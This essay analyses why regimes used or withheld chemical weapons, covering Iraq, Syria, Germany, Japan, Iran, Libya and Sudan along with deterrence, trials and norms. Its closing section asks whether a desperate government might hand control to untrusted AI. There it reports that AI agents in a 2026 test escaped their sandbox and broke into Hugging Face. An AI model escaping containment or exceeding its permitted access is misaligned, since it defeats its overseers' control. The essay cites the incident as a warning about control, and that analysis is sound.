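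The Ghouta attack changed this, though not smoothly. On 29 August the British parliament voted by 285 to 272 against preparing for military action. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike Syria but would ask Congress first, and Congress soon looked likely to refuse. On 9 September the secretary of state, John Kerry, promised that any strike would be "unbelievably small". Asked how Assad could avoid one, Kerry suggested handing over every chemical weapon within a week, but added that it wouldn't happen. Russia's foreign minister took up the idea the same day. By 14 September the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons by the middle of 2014.

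Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had taken the last of them out of the country by late June 2014. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals removed in 2014 have since been destroyed, and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

The deal also helped Assad. It averted the air strikes, and for nine months foreign governments needed his cooperation to get the chemicals to the coast. When his helicopters began their chlorine campaign in Hama in April 2014, some of the declared stock was still in Syria, so governments that wanted it removed had a reason not to confront him.

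### Russia's vetoes and the strikes of 2017 and 2018

Security Council Resolution 2118, which endorsed the deal in September 2013, provided for sanctions or military action if Syria broke it. But any such measure required another vote, and Russia could veto it. Russia vetoed six draft resolutions on chemical weapons in Syria between February 2017 and April 2018. The first, which China also vetoed, would have imposed sanctions. The others included one condemning the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun and several that would have kept investigators at work or appointed new ones.

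Russia was in much the same position towards Syria as the United States had been towards Iraq. It had more influence over Assad than any other government except perhaps Iran, because its aircraft were helping to keep him in power. It had also guaranteed the 2013 deal, but it was unlikely to risk his defeat to enforce it. Its vetoes meant that only governments willing to act without the Security Council's approval could punish him.

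In April 2017, three days after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, Donald Trump ordered a strike on Shayrat, the air base from which the attacking aircraft had flown. American ships fired 59 cruise missiles, destroying some planes, but others were using the base again within days. The United States also imposed sanctions on 271 employees of the Syrian research centre responsible for the weapons.

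After the strike, chlorine attacks continued, but there were no further confirmed sarin attacks. Assad may have decided that Trump would punish him for using sarin but not chlorine. For a year, Trump did not retaliate for chlorine attacks. Then chlorine killed 43 people at Douma, and a week later, on 14 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites connected with the chemical weapons programme.

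Reports of gas attacks became very rare after that. The most useful evidence comes from the government's offensive against Idlib, a long campaign with heavy losses that ran from April 2019 to March 2020. GPPi had counted 58 chlorine attacks in that province in the spring of 2015. During the 2019–20 offensive, the American government accused Assad of one chlorine attack, in May 2019, just across the provincial border in Latakia.

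The 2018 strikes probably contributed to this restraint, but the evidence is not conclusive. By 2019 Assad had powerful Russian air support and no longer feared defeat, so he had less use for gas. Russia may also have told him to stop. All three explanations fit the argument that a safe regime is easier to deter, so even limited strikes may have been enough to deter him in 2018, even if they would not have been in 2013.

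### Did the threats against Syria work?

Critics of Obama's policy point out that about 90% of the confirmed attacks came after August 2013. GPPi's 2019 list supports this figure, with 33 attacks before Ghouta and about 300 from that day on. But the figure exaggerates the change, because the list covers only eight months before Ghouta and 56 months after it. The rate rose from about four attacks a month to a little over five. Better reporting after Ghouta could explain some or all of the increase.

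A steady rate of attacks is still a poor result for a policy meant to stop them. Assad went on using gas about as often as before, although he had signed a treaty, foreign inspectors were in the country and he knew he had narrowly avoided American air strikes.

The case for partial success rests on Assad's apparent shift from sarin to chlorine after Ghouta. GPPi's list includes about one sarin attack per month in the period before Ghouta. Investigators confirmed none between Ghouta and March 2017, then at least three that spring. The shift probably saved many lives, because sarin is far deadlier. Obama later said he was proud of holding back from the strike. An air strike could not have safely destroyed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the small one Kerry described would not have targeted them.

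In a 2020 article in Security Studies, the political scientists Wyn Bowen, Jeffrey Knopf and Matthew Moran argue that American deterrence failed in Syria but compellence largely succeeded. Deterrence tries to stop an opponent from doing something, while compellence tries to make the opponent do something, such as give up a weapon.

One reason for the difference may be that Obama could check whether Assad was handing over his declared stocks, and everyone could see what would happen if he refused. A small chlorine attack was harder to prove, and no government wanted to start a war over one. Assad also lost fairly little by giving up most of his sarin, because he could still use chlorine, barrel bombs and artillery. A promise never to use any gas would have taken away a method his commanders found useful.

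On this evidence, the threats did not enforce the CWC's ban on all use of chemical weapons, but they did enforce a weaker rule against mass killing with nerve agents. Even that depended on Assad being honest about his stocks, but he kept enough sarin for the attacks of 2017.

### The weapons Assad kept

OPCW inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration from the beginning. They raised 26 problems with it after 2014 and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW. The old government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the inspectors now have information that more than 100 other locations may have been involved.

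Inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, after Syria's new authorities let them into suspected sites. Samples from barrels buried at another site contained two chemical warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could deal with them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

The destruction of 42 of the bombs in August was the first that the OPCW had verified in Syria since 2014. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reported it to the Security Council on 3 September 2026, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The bombs belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions, so they were not ready for use. Nakamitsu added that Syria had found another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. Syria's ambassador complained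 that Israeli attacks had interrupted some searches and put the teams at risk.

The work was continuing at the end of the year. In early November inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). On 26 November Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

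These discoveries prove that Assad broke the 2013 deal, but not yet on what scale. A few dozen empty bombs would be a small remainder compared with 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the unresolved problems in the declaration involve what the inspectors call large quantities of agents and munitions. The inspectors can't yet say whether Assad hid these, used them or destroyed them without keeping records.

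### Syria's lost vote

The OPCW itself did not punish Syria until four years after the March 2017 attacks on Ltamenah. In July 2020, after its investigators had blamed Syria for the attacks, its Executive Council gave the government 90 days to declare the weapons and sites involved and everything else it still held, and to resolve the problems with its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its voting rights, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran voted against. Newsday notes that no member had received this sanction before.

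The right to vote in The Hague probably mattered little to Assad, who had by then survived a civil war and two rounds of missile strikes. The suspension outlasted his rule and became a problem for the people who overthrew him. On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal sponsored by 67 states (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*).

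In May, the OPCW had reported that Syria still had not completed any of the three measures. The Council could restore Syria's rights anyway because the member states had authorised it in November 2025 to consider partial progress. This was a sensible way to treat a new government that was opening its sites to inspectors. It also shows a weakness in penalties against states, because a ruler can leave the penalties to his successors.

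### Trials and warrants

Iraqi leaders faced trial only because an American-led invasion removed them in 2003. The trial over the Anfal, the campaign against the Kurds, opened in August 2006. Iraq hanged Saddam that December for the killing of 148 people from the town of Dujail, before the court reached a verdict on the Anfal. In June 2007 the court sentenced his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid and two others to death. Al-Majid received a separate death sentence for the Halabja attack in January 2010, and Iraq hanged him eight days later.

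In November 2023, while Assad was still in power, French judges issued a warrant for his arrest over the chemical attacks of August 2013. An appeal court upheld it the following June, but France's highest court overturned it on 25 July 2025 because Assad had immunity as head of state when it was issued, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *One step forward and one step back in the pursuit of justice* (2025). Because he had since lost office, the judges could issue another, and the news agency AFP reported in October 2025 that they had done so within days of the ruling. Assad lives in Russia, which has shown no sign of handing him over.

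The ruling complicates deterrence because it gives a ruler whom foreign courts can't prosecute while he holds office one more reason to stay there by any means that work. Once he has gone, immunity does not cover his subordinates in the same way, and they are easier to catch. In November 2026 Lebanon arrested Bassam al-Hassan, a general who had run the security and military office in Assad's palace. He arrived in Paris on 2 December, as ABC News reports in *Former Assad aide held in France over chemical attack that killed hundreds* (2026). The next day a French judge charged him with complicity in crimes against humanity, according to Euronews' *L'ex-général syrien Bassam al-Hassan mis en examen en France* (2026). The French investigation into Ghouta began in 2021 with a complaint from a French-Syrian woman and a Syrian human rights group.

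Syria's own courts have moved faster but less openly. In August 2026 a Damascus court tried Assad in his absence, convicted him of murder and incitement to murder, and sentenced him to death. The main defendant present was a security chief from Daraa, where the uprising began. Xinhua's *Syrian court sentences former President Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia* (2026) mentions no chemical weapons charge. Abdulghany (2026) objects in *A Verdict with No Public Record* that the court had not published its reasons by November, so outsiders can't assess the evidence. The government is preparing a first hearing for suspects from the chemical weapons programme, according to CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

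### Which penalties came in time

A penalty can affect a ruler's decision only if the ruler knows about it, or has good reason to expect it, beforehand. In these two cases, penalties came from days to decades after the chemical attacks.

| Response | Delay after the attacks it answered | Likely effect on later use |
|---|---|---|
| American protest to Iraq, November 1983 | About four months | Possibly a pause until February 1984 |
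| Security Council names Iraq, March 1986 | Over two and a half years | None visible |
| Obama's threat to strike, August 2013 | Ten days | Syria gave up most of its stock; sarin became rare |
| American strike, April 2017 | Three days | No confirmed sarin attack since |
| Allied strikes, April 2018 | One week | Probably helped to end regular chlorine attacks |
| OPCW suspends Syria's vote, April 2021 | Four years | None visible |
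| Death sentence for al-Majid, June 2007 | Nineteen years | None on Iraq's use |
| French charges against al-Hassan, December 2026 | Thirteen years | None on Syria's use |

The trials might still influence other rulers and, perhaps more, the officers who carry out their orders. A Syrian general in 2013 had little reason to expect that a French judge would pursue him. Al-Hassan's case now shows that this can happen, but the prospect of arrest thirteen years later may matter little to an officer compared with the danger of disobeying.

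The responses that seem to have worked were quick, and all came from the United States, alone or with allies. Speed alone was not enough, because the 1983 protest to Iraq was also fairly quick and at best delayed the next attacks by three months. The United States followed that protest with closer relations with Iraq, whereas in Syria it could threaten force against a government it did not want to save.

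The timing also limits what we can learn from these successes about desperation. Iraq's defences were holding in November 1983. Assad was stronger in September 2013 than he had been the previous winter, and by 2018 he had nearly won. Obama's red line was the only one of these threats made before either ruler's first recorded use of gas. Assad was losing ground at the time, and the first recorded attack came four months later.

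## Threatened regimes that held back, and what wider data show

Iraq and Syria can't prove the desperation thesis, because researchers study them for having used gas. A list of users will always include desperate governments, since governments mostly use gas in wars and many wars go badly. The thesis is about the share of threatened regimes with chemical weapons that go on to use them. If 20 such regimes came close to overthrow and two of them used gas, every user would have been desperate, but nine in ten desperate regimes would have held back.

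To test the thesis, we therefore need to look at threatened regimes whether or not they used their weapons. The episodes below are well known, not a random sample, so a percentage calculated from them would mean little. They are more useful for comparing the circumstances of regimes that used gas with those of regimes that didn't.

| Regime | Threat | Chemical weapons available | Used? | Likely reason |
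|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1945 | Allied armies overrunning the country | Thousands of tonnes, including tabun | Not in battle | Fear of retaliation, then a collapsing army |
| Iran, 1980–88 | Invasion, then gas attacks and missiles | None at first, some mustard by the end | Disputed, and small at most | Religious objection and lack of capability |
| Iraq, January–February 1991 | A far stronger coalition | A large stock | No | Fear of a nuclear attack; gas kept in reserve |
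| Iraq, March 1991 | Revolt across much of the country | What remained of that stock | Yes | Rebels had no means of retaliation |
| Iraq, 2003 | Invasion to remove Saddam | None ready for use | No | Nothing to use |
| Libya, 2011 | Rebels with NATO air support | About 11 tonnes of mustard, few shells | No | Little it could use under NATO's watch |
| Sudan, 2024 | Paramilitaries holding most of the capital | Chlorine | Probably; the army denies it | Military deadlock |
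| Syria, November–December 2024 | Rebels advancing on Damascus | Undeclared remnants, chlorine | No known attack | Army collapsed within days |

### Iraq and the coalition in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991, sent in ground troops on 24 February and stopped four days later, after driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Saddam believed gas had saved him from Iran, but he did not use it against the coalition.

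The usual explanation is that Saddam Hussein feared American retaliation. On 9 January the American secretary of state, James Baker, met Tariq Aziz in Geneva and hinted that Iraq would risk nuclear retaliation if it used chemical weapons. *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter that draws on captured Iraqi records, confirms that Iraq's leaders feared a nuclear attack, but their fear began well before Baker spoke. In October a committee in Baghdad studied what a 20-kiloton bomb would do to the city. In November Aziz warned his colleagues that using chemical weapons would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". In December officials held a large evacuation drill in a Baghdad suburb.

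The Iraqis overestimated the danger of nuclear retaliation. President George H. W. Bush had rejected using nuclear weapons even in response to a chemical attack, and an American newspaper had reported in October that the military had no plans to use them. Iraq's leaders seem to have held back from using chemical weapons partly because of a nuclear threat they had inferred.

According to an article in The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, Baker brought a letter from Bush that warned Saddam against destroying Kuwait's oil fields or using chemical or biological weapons. Saddam ignored the warning about oil. He let commanders decide when to blow up the installations, and the fields burned. But he kept close control of the chemical weapons, and put a trusted bodyguard in charge of sending a code word to the missile commander.

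An American warning alone can't explain why Saddam burned oil but held back gas. Burning oil was useful immediately because the smoke disrupted coalition air operations. He valued gas mainly as a reserve that might deter a nuclear attack or an advance on Baghdad, and using it early would have lost him much of that advantage. He also had less reason to expect an American nuclear strike in response to burning oil than in response to gas.

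In a 2010 talk summarised by The Washington Institute, Palkki, who later studied the Halabja attack, considered three common explanations for Saddam's restraint and found them insufficient even in combination. He argued that Saddam thought a nuclear attack was possible whether or not Iraq used gas. Saddam had also believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him, so the threat of regime change was not new. Technical problems can't fully explain his restraint either. Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, told him in January that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready, and Iraqi missiles could reach Israel and Saudi Arabia.

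Palkki's points about nuclear attack and regime change are weaker than they look, because a threat can deter someone who already fears an attack if he thinks his own actions would make it more likely. Saddam could have thought a nuclear attack was possible anyway and still expected using gas to make one much more likely, as Aziz evidently did. He could also have believed that Washington wanted him gone without wanting to give it a reason to march on Baghdad. As for Kamel's assurance, Saddam's officials had good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the victorious coalition found no sign that Iraq had moved chemical weapons into the Kuwaiti theatre, so its troops there may have had none to use, though Iraq did have chemical warheads for its missiles.

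*Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov, 2013) focuses on the 43 missiles Iraq fired at Israeli cities, all with conventional warheads. Golov argues that American and Israeli deterrence did little to keep Iraq from using unconventional ones. On his reading of the captured records, Saddam thought he could hit Israel with unconventional weapons and planned to do so under certain conditions, which never arose. Golov warns that the records are incomplete, because Saddam had ordered his staff not to document secret weapons projects and had appointed a committee to erase existing records of them.

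But Saddam probably set those conditions because he feared retaliation. In mid-January he told his advisers that Iraq would use its other warheads "in return for the warheads they use", though he had gassed Iranian troops for years without waiting for Iran to use gas first. Golov's evidence makes it less likely that any particular American or Israeli threat stopped him, but it is compatible with a more general fear of what the two countries could do.

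Saddam may have had another condition for using gas. The Iraq Survey Group's *Chemical Warfare and the Defense of Baghdad* mentions reporting that he had decided before the war to use it if coalition troops crossed a line running west from the southern city of Amara. The troops reached the Euphrates but stopped south of that line. If that reporting is right, Saddam was saving his gas for the kind of emergency the desperation thesis describes.

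For most of the war, the coalition probably did not threaten the Iraqi regime's survival. Its declared aim was to free Kuwait, and its ground troops were far from Baghdad. On 24 February one of Saddam's colleagues said privately that the enemy now meant to occupy Iraq and "remove the regime", but the fighting ended four days later. Iraq's restraint is therefore good evidence that Saddam feared escalation, but weaker evidence of what he would have done if he had expected to fall.

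### Sarin against the March uprising

That test came within days, when much of Iraq rose in revolt after the defeat and Shia rebels in the south captured the city of Karbala. According to the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iraq Used Sarin in 1991*, members of the chemical weapons programme later told the Iraq Survey Group that Kamel had ordered them to prepare chemical munitions. He asked for VX, but there was none, so they chose sarin. They rejected mustard because it was too easy to detect.

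On 7 March technicians prepared sarin bombs, and helicopters flew against rebels near Karbala. One account puts the number of bombs at 10 to 20 and another at up to 32. Most of them probably malfunctioned. After an angry call about the failure, the programme's staff supplied tear gas bombs instead, and helicopters dropped up to 200 of them around Karbala and Najaf. It isn't clear how many people the sarin harmed.

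Kamel was taking a considerable risk, because American troops were still in southern Iraq. An American intelligence report of 8 March, quoted in the US Department of Defense's *Possible Post War Use of Chemical War Agents Against Civilians by Iraq* (2000), indicated that Iraq was considering using "special ordnance" against the town of Hilla. Another source reported a possible decision to use chemical weapons at Najaf, where, according to the department, earlier attempts to put down the revolt had failed. By the end of the month Iraq had almost completely suppressed the uprising, mostly without chemical weapons.

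The March attacks are some of the best evidence for the desperation thesis. Saddam's rule was in immediate danger, and his government turned to gas at once. But the enemy had also changed, and the rebels had no nuclear weapons, no air force and little protection against gas. *Chemical Weapons and the Gulf War* (Cigar, 1992), written before outsiders had confirmed the sarin attack, suggested that weaker states would not use chemical weapons against a much more powerful enemy, however ruthless their leaders. In March, Iraq used them against a weaker enemy, which fits the other half of that argument.

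We can't separate the two causes by comparing February with March alone. But the decision against mustard suggests that the regime still feared the Americans. It wanted a gas that would help against the rebels without alerting the one army that could overthrow it.

Saddam apparently thought both decisions had worked. The Iraq Survey Group reports that he believed his unconventional weapons had deterred the coalition from going beyond Kuwait and had helped crush the revolt.

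### Germany and Japan in 1945

Germany in 1945 is a harder case for the thesis that desperate regimes turn to chemical weapons. Hitler's government had about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent against which the Allies had no effective protection. By the spring the government was certain to fall, yet it never used gas on the battlefield. Moral horror can't have been the reason, because the same government murdered millions of people in gas chambers.

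Fear of retaliation is a good explanation for Germany's restraint in the earlier years. In 1943 Otto Ambros, an executive at the chemical company IG Farben, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. The Allies had not discovered tabun, so Germany, like Iraq, held back partly because it overestimated its enemy. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that some Nazi leaders discussed using nerve agents late in 1944, but that sensible officers thought it insane because Allied bombers would retaliate against unprotected German cities. Speer was on trial for his life and wanted to appear sensible, but his account of the military problem is plausible.

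This explanation is weaker for the last weeks of the war. On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry, bridges and railways, so he was no longer trying to spare the country. By then the army was short of fuel, aircraft and working railways, and gas would not have saved it. The threat of punishment can also still influence a doomed ruler's subordinates when it means nothing to him. Many of the men who would have had to carry out an order to use gas expected to outlive Hitler. Speer and others obstructed the demolitions, and they would have had at least as much reason to obstruct a gas attack, for which the Allies might hang them.

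Japan used gas many times in China, which had little protection and could not retaliate with gas. In the same war, apart from isolated incidents, it did not use gas against American forces, even as they approached its main islands in 1945. Roosevelt had publicly promised to retaliate for any gas attack. If danger were the main cause of gas use, we would expect Japan to have used it more against the United States, which threatened it far more than China ever had.

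### Iran's religious objection

Iran had a stronger justification for using gas than any other country in the table, because Iraq was gassing its soldiers. *Chemical weapons, Ayatollah Khomeini and Islamic law* (Simonen, 2017) examines whether religion restrained Iran. Khomeini and other senior clerics condemned chemical weapons under the Islamic law of war, which they interpreted as forbidding poison, indiscriminate killing, unnecessary suffering and damage to the environment. Iran at first responded to the attacks with diplomacy, hoping other governments would make Iraq stop.

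Mohsen Rafighdoost, the wartime minister for the Revolutionary Guards, said in a 2014 interview that he had proposed work on unconventional weapons after the large Iraqi gas attacks of early 1984, and that Khomeini had refused on religious grounds. Some caution is warranted because he gave this account thirty years later, when Iran was trying to persuade the world that its religion ruled out nuclear weapons.

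Lack of capability is a simpler explanation for Iran's restraint during much of the war. Iran had no chemical weapons when Iraq invaded, and Simonen cites Zanders's judgement that it was probably unable to retaliate between 1984 and 1987. It may have had a useful capability by the end of 1987, but by then it was losing the war and had reason to fear that Iraq would respond by gassing Iranian cities.

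The objection also weakened over time. The army and the Revolutionary Guards pressed Khomeini to authorise chemical weapons. One scholar whom Simonen cites reports that by 1984 Iranian troops had begun using captured Iraqi chemicals, though it is unclear whether the government had approved this. In December 1987 the prime minister, Mir-Hossein Mousavi, announced that Iran was making sophisticated chemical weapons. A few days later he retracted this, saying that Iran could make them but would do so only "when Islam allows us and when we are compelled". Zanders thinks such statements were mainly a weak attempt to deter Iraq and get the Security Council to act. Iran later told the OPCW that it had produced a limited quantity of mustard agent in pilot plants, with few munitions, and had destroyed them after the war. The OPCW certified its declarations in 1999.

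Iran comes closest of these cases to a government that took the norm seriously and then moved away from it under pressure. But its leaders were responding mainly to Iraqi gas attacks and the silence of other governments, not to an immediate threat of overthrow. Simonen concludes that religious rules did restrain Iran but needed outside support. If the Security Council had punished Iraq in 1984, the clerics who opposed chemical weapons would have had a much stronger argument.

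### Regimes with little left to use

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the clearest example in the table of existential military pressure, because the United States had told Saddam to leave the country or face war. Before the invasion, American intelligence received reports of a "red line" around Baghdad, beyond which Iraqi troops would use chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found that the red line was real but was the innermost ring of an ordinary defence that quickly broke down. The group found no chemical weapons ready for use and no evidence of a plan to use them.

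Many Iraqi generals had assumed that someone else was in charge of a secret chemical weapons plan, and some were shocked when Saddam told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. According to one report, his son Uday asked for chemical agents in mid-March 2003, and a scientist stalled before replying that Iraq could not make them. The intelligence officer who supposedly passed on the request denied that Uday had made it. Saddam had no chemical weapons to use in 2003, so we can't count it as a case of restraint, but it does show that disarmament can keep a desperate ruler from using them.

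Libya, under Muammar Gaddafi, joined the CWC in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. It had destroyed a little over half of this when the uprising began in February 2011. Gaddafi had also hidden several hundred mustard shells, which the new government declared after his death. No chemical attack is known from that war. Most of the remaining mustard agent was in bulk storage in the desert, NATO aircraft were overhead from March, and a gas attack would probably have brought more foreign forces into the war. There is no good evidence on whether Gaddafi considered one.

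No chemical attack has come to light from the twelve days in which rebels overthrew Assad. This is more surprising, because his commanders had years of experience using gas. The rebels attacked from Idlib on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo within days and reached Damascus on 8 December, when Assad fled to Moscow. The government still had undeclared chemical munitions and could have obtained chlorine, and its aircraft bombed rebel areas during the offensive. A small chemical attack might have gone unnoticed, but the rebels and rescue workers had reported hundreds before and had strong reason to report another.

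Assad's regime had used gas hundreds of times but seems not to have used it when it was closest to falling, possibly because its undeclared weapons were of little use. The bombs that inspectors have destroyed so far were unfilled. The regime also collapsed too quickly for a campaign of collective punishment, and soldiers who were abandoning their positions may not have obeyed an order to use gas. The missile strikes of 2018 may still have had some deterrent effect. Assad could also count on exile in Russia, which made losing power less dangerous for him than it had looked in 2012. Nobody has published evidence that would let us choose between these explanations.

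### Sudan's army in 2024

Sudan is the most recent case and the least certain. The army has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Radio Tamazuj's *Leaked files shed new light on Sudan Army’s alleged chemical weapons program* relays a New York Times report that the army turned to chemical weapons early in 2024 to break a stalemate, when the RSF firmly held most of the capital, Khartoum. The government was working from Port Sudan, on the Red Sea, but like the Syrian government when it attacked Ghouta, it was not about to lose the war.

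The United States imposed sanctions on the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, in January 2025. In April it formally determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, but it published no evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan’s Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) explains that the first public support came from the broadcaster France 24. Its journalists traced images to a military base and the nearby al-Jaili oil refinery, both then under RSF control. The images showed chlorine containers beside small craters and a yellow-green cloud. Human Rights Watch independently confirmed the locations of the videos.

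The attacks took place on 5 and 13 September 2024. Kimball (2026), in *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*, describes them as part of an attempt to retake the refinery and points out that only the army had the aircraft for them. An Indian company had exported the chlorine after the Sudanese importer assured it that the chemical was for treating drinking water.

Two American newspapers published much larger claims in September 2026, including an alleged stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. Semafor's *New dossier sheds light on Sudan chemical weapons allegations* (2026) reports that the material came from security officials of an unnamed Middle Eastern country. Il Foglio's *The strange coincidences surrounding the scoops on chemical weapons in Sudan* (2026) questions why the stories appeared just before a UN vote on extending an arms embargo and two weeks before Burhan was due to speak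 in New York. Several governments in the region have taken sides in the war, so the concern is reasonable. It applies more to the evidence for a large programme than to the evidence France 24 had gathered a year earlier for the two attacks.

Former OPCW officials also interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026), they found credible evidence that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals in several incidents, but not enough to conclude that chemical weapons were responsible. Two witnesses to the refinery attack said around 20 workers had developed breathing problems.

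Sudan denies the allegations. In *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, Flatoff (2026) reports that a government committee found no evidence for them in the places it examined. The foreign ministry says it invited American experts to investigate and got no answer. The United States, which added new sanctions in July 2026, wants Sudan to give the OPCW full access instead. On 24 November, OPCW members left Sudan out when they chose African states for the Executive Council from May 2027.

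On present evidence, the army probably used chlorine in September 2024. If so, it attacked an enemy that had no comparable weapon with a chemical it could legally own, and then denied doing so, as Assad's government had done.

### A century of wars between states

A 2019 statistical article in the Nonproliferation Review avoided the problem of studying only users by including countries that had chemical weapons but never used them. It covered wars between states in the twentieth century. For each year of a war, it counted each country's conduct towards each enemy as a separate observation, so Iraq's conduct towards Iran in 1985 was one observation and Iran's conduct towards Iraq that year was another.

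The researchers compared two explanations for restraint, deterrence and norms. They used factor analysis to combine related data on military strength, alliances, nuclear capability and type of government into a smaller set of scores, then estimated how well those scores predicted chemical weapons use. Norms explained non-use better than deterrence did. In the data, no democracy at war with another democracy used gas.

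This result helps correct the impression from individual cases, where fear of retaliation seems to explain so much. Historians may notice deterrence more easily because leaders talk about it, whereas under a strong taboo nobody may raise the option, which leaves no record. But norms are difficult to measure, and the researchers call their two measures experimental. If a measure rises as more states join the Geneva Protocol, it will also track other changes over the century, including the arrival of better conventional weapons. Deterrence is just as hard to measure, because a dataset can record which weapons the United States had in 1990, but not that Aziz expected it to seize on an excuse to use them.

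The article also excludes civil wars, so it leaves out Assad's attacks, Iraq's gassing of the Kurds and of the rebels in March 1991, and Sudan. Since the 1980s most reported use by governments has been in civil wars, against people whom the Geneva Protocol did not clearly protect and who had no means of retaliation. A norm could strongly discourage states from using chemical weapons against each other and still do little to protect these people. The article's data sources also don't measure how close a government was to overthrow, so its result can't confirm or refute the desperation thesis.

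### Hidden support for chemical weapons

Opinion surveys can measure the norm more directly, although they reach ordinary citizens rather than rulers. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, suspected that some Americans who say they oppose chemical weapons privately support using them, so they ran three list experiments to find out. In a typical list experiment, half the participants see a list of policies and say how many they support, but not which ones. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive item. If the averages were 2.00 and 2.25, about 25% of people would support the sensitive item, though no one would have had to admit it. Researchers can then compare this figure with the answers to a direct question.

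In the three experiments, between 10% and 17% of Americans hid their support for chemical weapons when asked directly. In a summary for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), the researchers put hidden support at about 15% and open support at about 10%, so roughly a quarter of the public would accept chemical weapons use in war. They call people who hide their support "insincere norm-holders" and apply the idea to Assad, who told an interviewer that using such weapons was morally unacceptable.

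A large majority still opposes chemical weapons, and Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, found that this isn't only because people expect gas to kill more civilians. They asked 1,046 American adults to choose between military strikes that varied at random in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Expected deaths affected the choices most, but respondents preferred conventional weapons and even cluster munitions to chemical ones when deaths and effectiveness were the same. Respondents disliked only biological and nuclear weapons more than chemical ones.

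Blair and his colleagues warn that a shock like the attacks of 11 September 2001 could shrink the majority against chemical weapons. Their experiments did not test this, and people answering a survey in safety may not know what they would accept in a war. But the hidden support suggests that, in a desperate regime, a crisis may give leaders who never objected to gas a reason to say so, and make it harder for their colleagues to disagree, without changing what any of them believe about it.

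### What pressure predicts on its own

A military threat to a regime's survival is, on its own, a poor predictor of chemical weapons use. Germany in 1945 and Syria in December 2024 were about to fall, yet neither is known to have used gas in battle then. Iraq gassed Kurdish villages after its war with Iran was over and its government was safe.

The enemy's ability to retaliate better distinguishes the cases in which governments used chemical weapons from those in which they held back. Iraq used gas against Iranian infantry, Kurdish villagers and the rebels of 1991, but not against the coalition. Japan used it in China but largely not against the Americans. Assad used it against rebels, and Sudan's army probably did too. In each of these cases the government had good reason to think that its victims could not retaliate in kind, and in most of them it also had good reason to think that no stronger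 power would intervene to help them. The exceptions are Libya and Syria in their regimes' final months, where a shortage of usable weapons or of time may have prevented their use.

A regime also needs officers who will carry out an order to use gas, which may be why gas is less common at the very end than the phrase "last resort" implies. Iraq in 1983, Syria in 2012 and Sudan in 2024 had suffered serious losses, but their armies still worked and their commanders could expect to be in their posts a year later. Once an army starts to dissolve, its officers think about their own futures and have less reason to commit a war crime for the regime. If that is right, the danger is greatest when a regime is losing or stuck but still firmly in control of its forces.

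These conditions come from the same few cases they are meant to explain, and patterns are easy to find in a dozen episodes in hindsight. Sudan is the closest to a new test, but the OPCW has not yet investigated there.

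## What the record suggests about norms against empowering untrusted AI

A government that is losing a war but still controls its forces may soon find an AI system that nobody can yet trust more tempting than gas. It could give the system control of weapons, computer networks or part of its military command, hoping the system will do better than its officers. Nobody has reported a government doing this on a scale that could decide a war, so the history of chemical weapons can only suggest how a desperate government might behave and how well a norm might restrain it.

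Whether an AI is untrusted depends on the evidence about it, so a system that does exactly what its makers intend is still untrusted if they can't show this beforehand. Trust also depends on the task. Engineers may have good evidence that a system can steer a drone back to base, but none about how it would run a country's air defences. An AI has real control when its decisions take effect before a person could realistically stop them. An AI that drafts orders for a general to consider doesn't have real control, but it comes close if the general has only ten seconds for each order.

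Current systems give good reasons for doubt. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites the break-in in arguing that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. OpenAI was trying to confine those agents, whereas a government that wanted an AI to win a war would give it access on purpose.

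### The norms of late 2026

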